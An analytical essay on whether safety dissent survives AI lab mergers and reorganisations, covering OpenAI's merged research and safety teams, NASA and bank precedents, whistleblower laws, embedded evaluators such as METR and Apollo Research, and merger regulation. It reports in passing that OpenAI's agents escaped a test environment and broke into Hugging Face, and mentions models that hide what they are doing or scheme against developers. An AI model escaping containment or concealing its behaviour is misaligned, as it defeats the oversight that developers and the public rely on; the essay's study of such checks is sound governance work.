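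The case against the merger is that Glaese now has to both deliver new models and judge the objections to them. Before the merger, a disagreement between research and safety had to go to someone above both, who would hear each side from its own leader. Now Glaese can settle it without anyone more senior learning of it. Even when acting in good faith, a manager who badly needs a model to be ready will tend to find the reassuring test results more convincing.

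One event supports the favourable reading. Around the start of October, less than three months after the merger, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its flagship Astra model because the new version had failed the company's own safety tests. This suggests that safety staff still had some influence. But that same week California's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about its security incidents, and American regulators had opened an inquiry into its safety practices. Under that scrutiny, OpenAI might have shelved the launch regardless of whom its safety staff reported to.

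Much of the worst evidence against OpenAI predates the merger, so it doesn't settle how the merger affected safety either. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI rejected that description, but if it was accurate, the cuts began while the company still had a separate head of safety. The test environment that failed to contain the agents was presumably also built under the old structure.

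Better evidence would have to come from OpenAI's internal records, where the two readings predict different things.

| What to examine | If safety staff gained influence | If one manager gained too much control |
|---|---|---|
| When safety staff first test a new model | Early in training, when changes are cheap | Shortly before launch, as under a separate team |
| Length of testing after a rival releases a model | Stays the same | Shrinks |
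| Disagreements that Glaese settled | Some went against the schedule | Nearly all favoured the schedule |
| Safety's share of computing power | Holds steady as a launch approaches | Falls as a launch approaches |
| Serious problems that outsiders find after release | Become rarer in comparable models | Stay as common or increase |

Counting objections wouldn't show whether the merger improved safety or discouraged dissent, because either would reduce the number. Suppose that safety staff asked for ten delays in the year before the merger and got four, then asked for four the following year and got three. Their success rate rose from 40% to 75%, but they may have fixed the other six problems during training, or they may have stopped asking for delays they expected to lose. Outside testers could find out by checking the models that nobody objected to. If they find few serious flaws, the lack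 of objections was probably a good sign.

Resignations are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's head of safeguards research, Mrinank Sharma, quit in February 2026, the same week as a departure from OpenAI, and another Anthropic researcher resigned that September with dire warnings about AI, although Anthropic had not folded its safety teams into other groups. Departures from OpenAI after July would therefore mean little unless they outnumbered those at its rivals and the people leaving could name decisions that had gone differently under the old structure.

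## Reporting lines, legal protection and outside monitors: do they keep dissent alive?

Safety teams can lose arguments with their managers at any lab, but after a merger it also matters whether those managers can move, silence or dismiss the people who disagree. Labs can give safety staff separate managers, legislatures can forbid retaliation, outside assessors can examine the models directly, and the parties to a deal can write promises into it. A new owner can undo some of these safeguards much more easily than others.

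### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a safety culture at NASA "straining to hold together the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program". Investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety system, because the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster had already criticised NASA for a "silent safety" system that lacked money, staff, independence and authority.

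The managers who answered for the shuttle's schedule and budget could also waive its technical standards. The board wanted only an independent technical authority to have that power, according to the recommendations on Spaceflight Now. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself whether each shuttle was ready to launch, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's FlightGlobal article. The power to define an anomaly mattered because foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

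In a merged AI lab, an equivalent authority would set the testing period for each model. The head of research could argue for cutting it from three months to three weeks, but only the authority could approve the change.

NASA carried out the recommendation only in part. It soon created an Engineering and Safety Center, which it said in its 2004 implementation plan was already providing independent tests and reviews. NASA set up the technical authority itself in early 2005, but within about two years a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had replaced it with a version that ran through the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. A critique on SpaceRef argues that a near-term launch date drove many of NASA's decisions about how to respond to the board, so schedule pressure affected even the reforms meant to resist it.

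The new system was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to endorse the next shuttle launch because foam could still break off the tank. They had no veto, and Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely, but that is little evidence of who was right, since even a launch with a one in 20 chance of disaster would usually succeed. The two officials still had more influence than the engineers who had worried about Columbia's wing, because their objection reached Griffin and went on the record.

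NASA still has technical authorities and a formal procedure for taking a dissenting opinion up to the administrator. A change of administrator was enough to get this safeguard redesigned, even without a change of ownership. The buyer of an AI lab could likewise redesign or abolish the lab's safeguards. Written reporting lines can also differ from real ones, as they did at Boeing, where some engineers kept answering to their old managers.

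### Banks with powerful risk officers

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) studied a larger sample, the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). They collected details of each company's risk management by hand and combined them into an index of how strong and independent that risk management was. The index is higher if, for example, the chief risk officer is among the five best-paid executives, earns more relative to the chief executive, or works with a board risk committee that meets often.

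Companies that scored highly on the index in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer risky mortgage securities and had smaller extreme losses in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the companies from 2000 to 2008 and found that risk was lower where the index was higher, even after accounting for size, profitability, governance, chief executives' incentives and lasting differences between companies. The version published in 2013 extended the period to 1995–2010 and found that a stronger risk function in one year went with smaller extreme losses and a higher return on assets in the next, so caution didn't seem to cost these banks money.

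A cautious chief executive might both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, so the officer may not be the cause of the lower risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows a better test of cause because it required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* used this as a natural experiment and found that neither requirement changed how much risk the banks took. One explanation it considers is that banks treated the requirements as a nuisance and complied only in form.

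The two results are compatible, because the law could create a post without giving its holder any influence. For a merged AI lab, they suggest checking how the head of safety's pay and rank compare with those of the head of research, not just whether the post exists. A buyer could keep the post but weaken it by moving it three levels down. Neither study recorded whether risk officers objected to particular trades, so the results are evidence about the strength of the office and only indirectly about its use for dissent.

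### What whistleblower laws cover

A law against retaliation doesn't depend on the owner's goodwill, as a reporting line does. But most such laws were written for people who report crimes, and many safety disputes are about decisions that are legal. The table compares two laws in force in December 2026 and a bill that Congress hasn't passed.

| Law | Who can use it | Where they can report | Does a lawful but risky decision qualify? |
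|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or similar colleagues who can investigate | Yes, if it creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe |
| EU AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The company or the authorities, and the public as a last resort or in an emergency | Only if it may also breach the Act |
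| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed, US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Managers, federal agencies or Congress | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a "catastrophe" roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as a model that escapes its developer's control.

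A researcher who wants two more months of testing because a model sometimes hides what it is doing might qualify for whistleblower protection. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, which is hard to show when the purpose of the extra testing is to find out how dangerous the model is. The researcher would have a stronger case if the lab had published a rule requiring three months of testing, because SB 53 makes large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. The researcher could then report a breach of the rule as a violation of the law, instead of reporting the danger. A new owner could still legally drop the rule, but would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

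The federal bill would help the same researcher more, since it has no threshold of deaths or damage and also covers contractors. The EU law covers the most kinds of worker, and since August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It doesn't protect people who simply disagree with a lawful release, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so careless testing may be a breach. A researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't use the EU law. Google DeepMind's London staff come under a British law that also protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

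None of these laws gives safety staff a general right to consult outside experts. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes on OpenAI's October 2026 firings, said existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to "private third parties or the press". Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Companies do have secrets worth keeping, but many of the people best able to judge a technical warning work at those groups.

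These protections survive a sale because they bind whoever employs the staff, and a purchase can strengthen them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief directors every quarter. It defines these developers partly by their revenue combined with that of their affiliates, so a small lab can take on these duties when a large company buys it. xAI's staff also gained federal protection for reporting fraud against shareholders when SpaceX sold shares to the public.

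An internal merger could weaken SB 53's protection, however, because coverage depends on a person's responsibilities. If managers move a safety researcher into a general research job, the researcher may no longer count as a covered employee. All these laws also work mainly by compensating people after retaliation, and they don't oblige a manager to act on a warning.

### Evaluators inside the labs

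In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's. These evaluators may independently find the same problem as a dissenter, which makes the problem harder to dismiss. They also give staff someone to talk to outside the reporting line.

Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, the non-profit that had investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in. They work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its first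 assessment under this kind of access, an 11-week review that included about 15 staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what that evidence means.

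OpenAI chose four assessors in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, METR, will look for misbehaviour in a large training run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

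The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the purchase had gone ahead, consolidation would have made an outside assessor part of OpenAI.

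| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on anything more |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact set categories | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | One report; OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
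| How it ends | Anthropic can withdraw the access | After four months | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

The rules on talking to staff matter most for dissent. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried employee therefore can't use Apollo as a confidential outlet. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might see a disagreement before anyone reported it.

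OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Limits on access also have legitimate uses, since an assessor who could read every message would learn trade secrets and private matters. But Transluce's agreement not to publish results on internal-only models leaves a large gap, because models can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing.

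Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry to restrain Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside. These ties can soften a report, although METR's readiness to publicise the redactions is some evidence of independence. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, is harder to answer.

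Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But bank examiners get their power from the law, so a company that buys a bank has to accept them, whereas a company that bought Anthropic could end METR's access. If the buyer hired the staff without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection, any agreement with evaluators could stay with the original company. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. Legal backing for their access would fix this weakness more directly than another voluntary promise.

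### The White House Accord

The White House Accord covers more companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) but is less detailed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it addresses board oversight, internal controls and audits. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by the end of January 2027.

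An auditor could help a dissenter by asking why managers ignored a warning. But the companies will choose and hire the auditors before the minimum standards exist, and the accord sets no penalty for dismissing a critical auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's current terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for federal legislation.

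In Gan's model, audits can reduce danger if they make labs put more effort into safety, but they don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The bank research is another reason to doubt the internal teams, since even legally requiring banks to appoint risk officers didn't reduce risk. Teams with the power to delay a release might do better, but the signatories can decide how much power to give them. A buyer from outside the six would inherit at most a moral obligation.

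### Promises made before a deal

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to assist a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to separate agreements.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has a strong commercial reason to decide that the rival doesn't. A rival could not easily force OpenAI to keep the promise, and a new owner could rewrite the charter.

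In the best-known cases, companies have a poor record of keeping promises of autonomy to the firms they buy. Despite Google's early assurances, DeepMind didn't get lasting control over military uses of its work. When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it said WhatsApp would stay independent, and told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match accounts on the two services. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information, less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, and left the merger in place. Both of WhatsApp's founders had left by the end of 2018.

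A contract can give dissenters more protection. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the agreement created an independent board to protect the company's social mission. In 2022, that board sued Unilever for selling the Israeli business against its wishes. A judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides later settled. In 2025, co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned, saying the promised independence was gone. The arrangement had lasted more than two decades and gave the board standing to sue, which a research team inside a merged lab would normally lack, but it couldn't guarantee that the board would win.

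These disputes are famous, and buyers that keep their promises attract less attention. An AI lab's founders could improve their chances of holding a buyer to its promises by specifying exactly what must survive the sale, such as a testing period or a right to publish, and who can sue if it doesn't.

### What regulators can demand

American merger law bars deals that may substantially lessen competition. Regulators can consider quality as well as price, so they could object to a merger that would end competition between two labs to build safer models. But they would struggle to block a deal just because the buyer has a careless culture.

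Two labs that defended their merger by saying that rivalry makes AI dangerous would probably meet an objection that the US Supreme Court made in 1978. The Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that antitrust law doesn't allow an inquiry into whether competition itself is good or bad. That case concerned an agreement between competitors, not a merger.

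Britain has more flexibility, because ministers can approve or block a merger on certain public-interest grounds and can ask Parliament to add new ones. In 2008, the government added financial stability as a ground so that Lloyds TSB could buy the failing bank HBOS despite concerns about competition. The merged bank then needed about £20 billion of public money. A government that approved a merger of AI labs for safety reasons would also risk creating a larger problem.

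Authorities can also approve a deal with conditions. The European Commission let Google buy the fitness-tracker company Fitbit only after Google agreed not to use Fitbit's health data for advertising for ten years and to let an independent trustee check that it complied. An authority could in principle preserve a lab's testing rule in the same way, but it would first have to show that losing the rule would harm competition.

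Officials outside competition law may have more freedom to demand safeguards. The US committee that reviews foreign investment can impose security conditions. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching terms the company had accepted when it merged with Sprint. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities to secure safety commitments. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk limits would allow it.

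This committee comes closer to an independent veto than anything else in these arrangements, and it can act on decisions that are lawful but risky. It will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. A buyer of OpenAI would have to deal with two state officials before removing the committee. But its members are directors of the parent organisation, so their independence depends on who appoints them.

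No merger condition helps if a deal never needs approval, which is usually true of internal mergers and can be true of mass hiring.

### Too many vetoes, or channels nobody trusts

Vetoes made the release committee in the earlier example more cautious, but each extra veto also blocks some harmless work. Suppose each reviewer independently stops half of all dangerous projects and 5% of safe ones. Going from four reviewers to five raises the share of dangerous projects stopped from 94% to 97%, and the share of safe projects stopped from 19% to 23%.

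Review boards can hinder safety research more than most research, because it often involves alarming requests, such as training a model to deceive people so that others can practise detecting deception. A merger can make this worse if the new lab requires approval from both partners' boards. One remedy would be a veto that expires after a few weeks unless a more senior body upholds it. That would limit the delay but bring back the risk that someone with a deadline makes the final decision.

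Staff may also distrust a formal channel, as many did at Boeing and the Birmingham hospitals. SB 53's monthly updates could reduce the distrust that comes from hearing nothing after a report, but an update doesn't prove that anyone investigated properly. Distrust is likely to be worst just after a merger, when staff from the smaller lab haven't yet seen what happens to people who use the new owner's channel.
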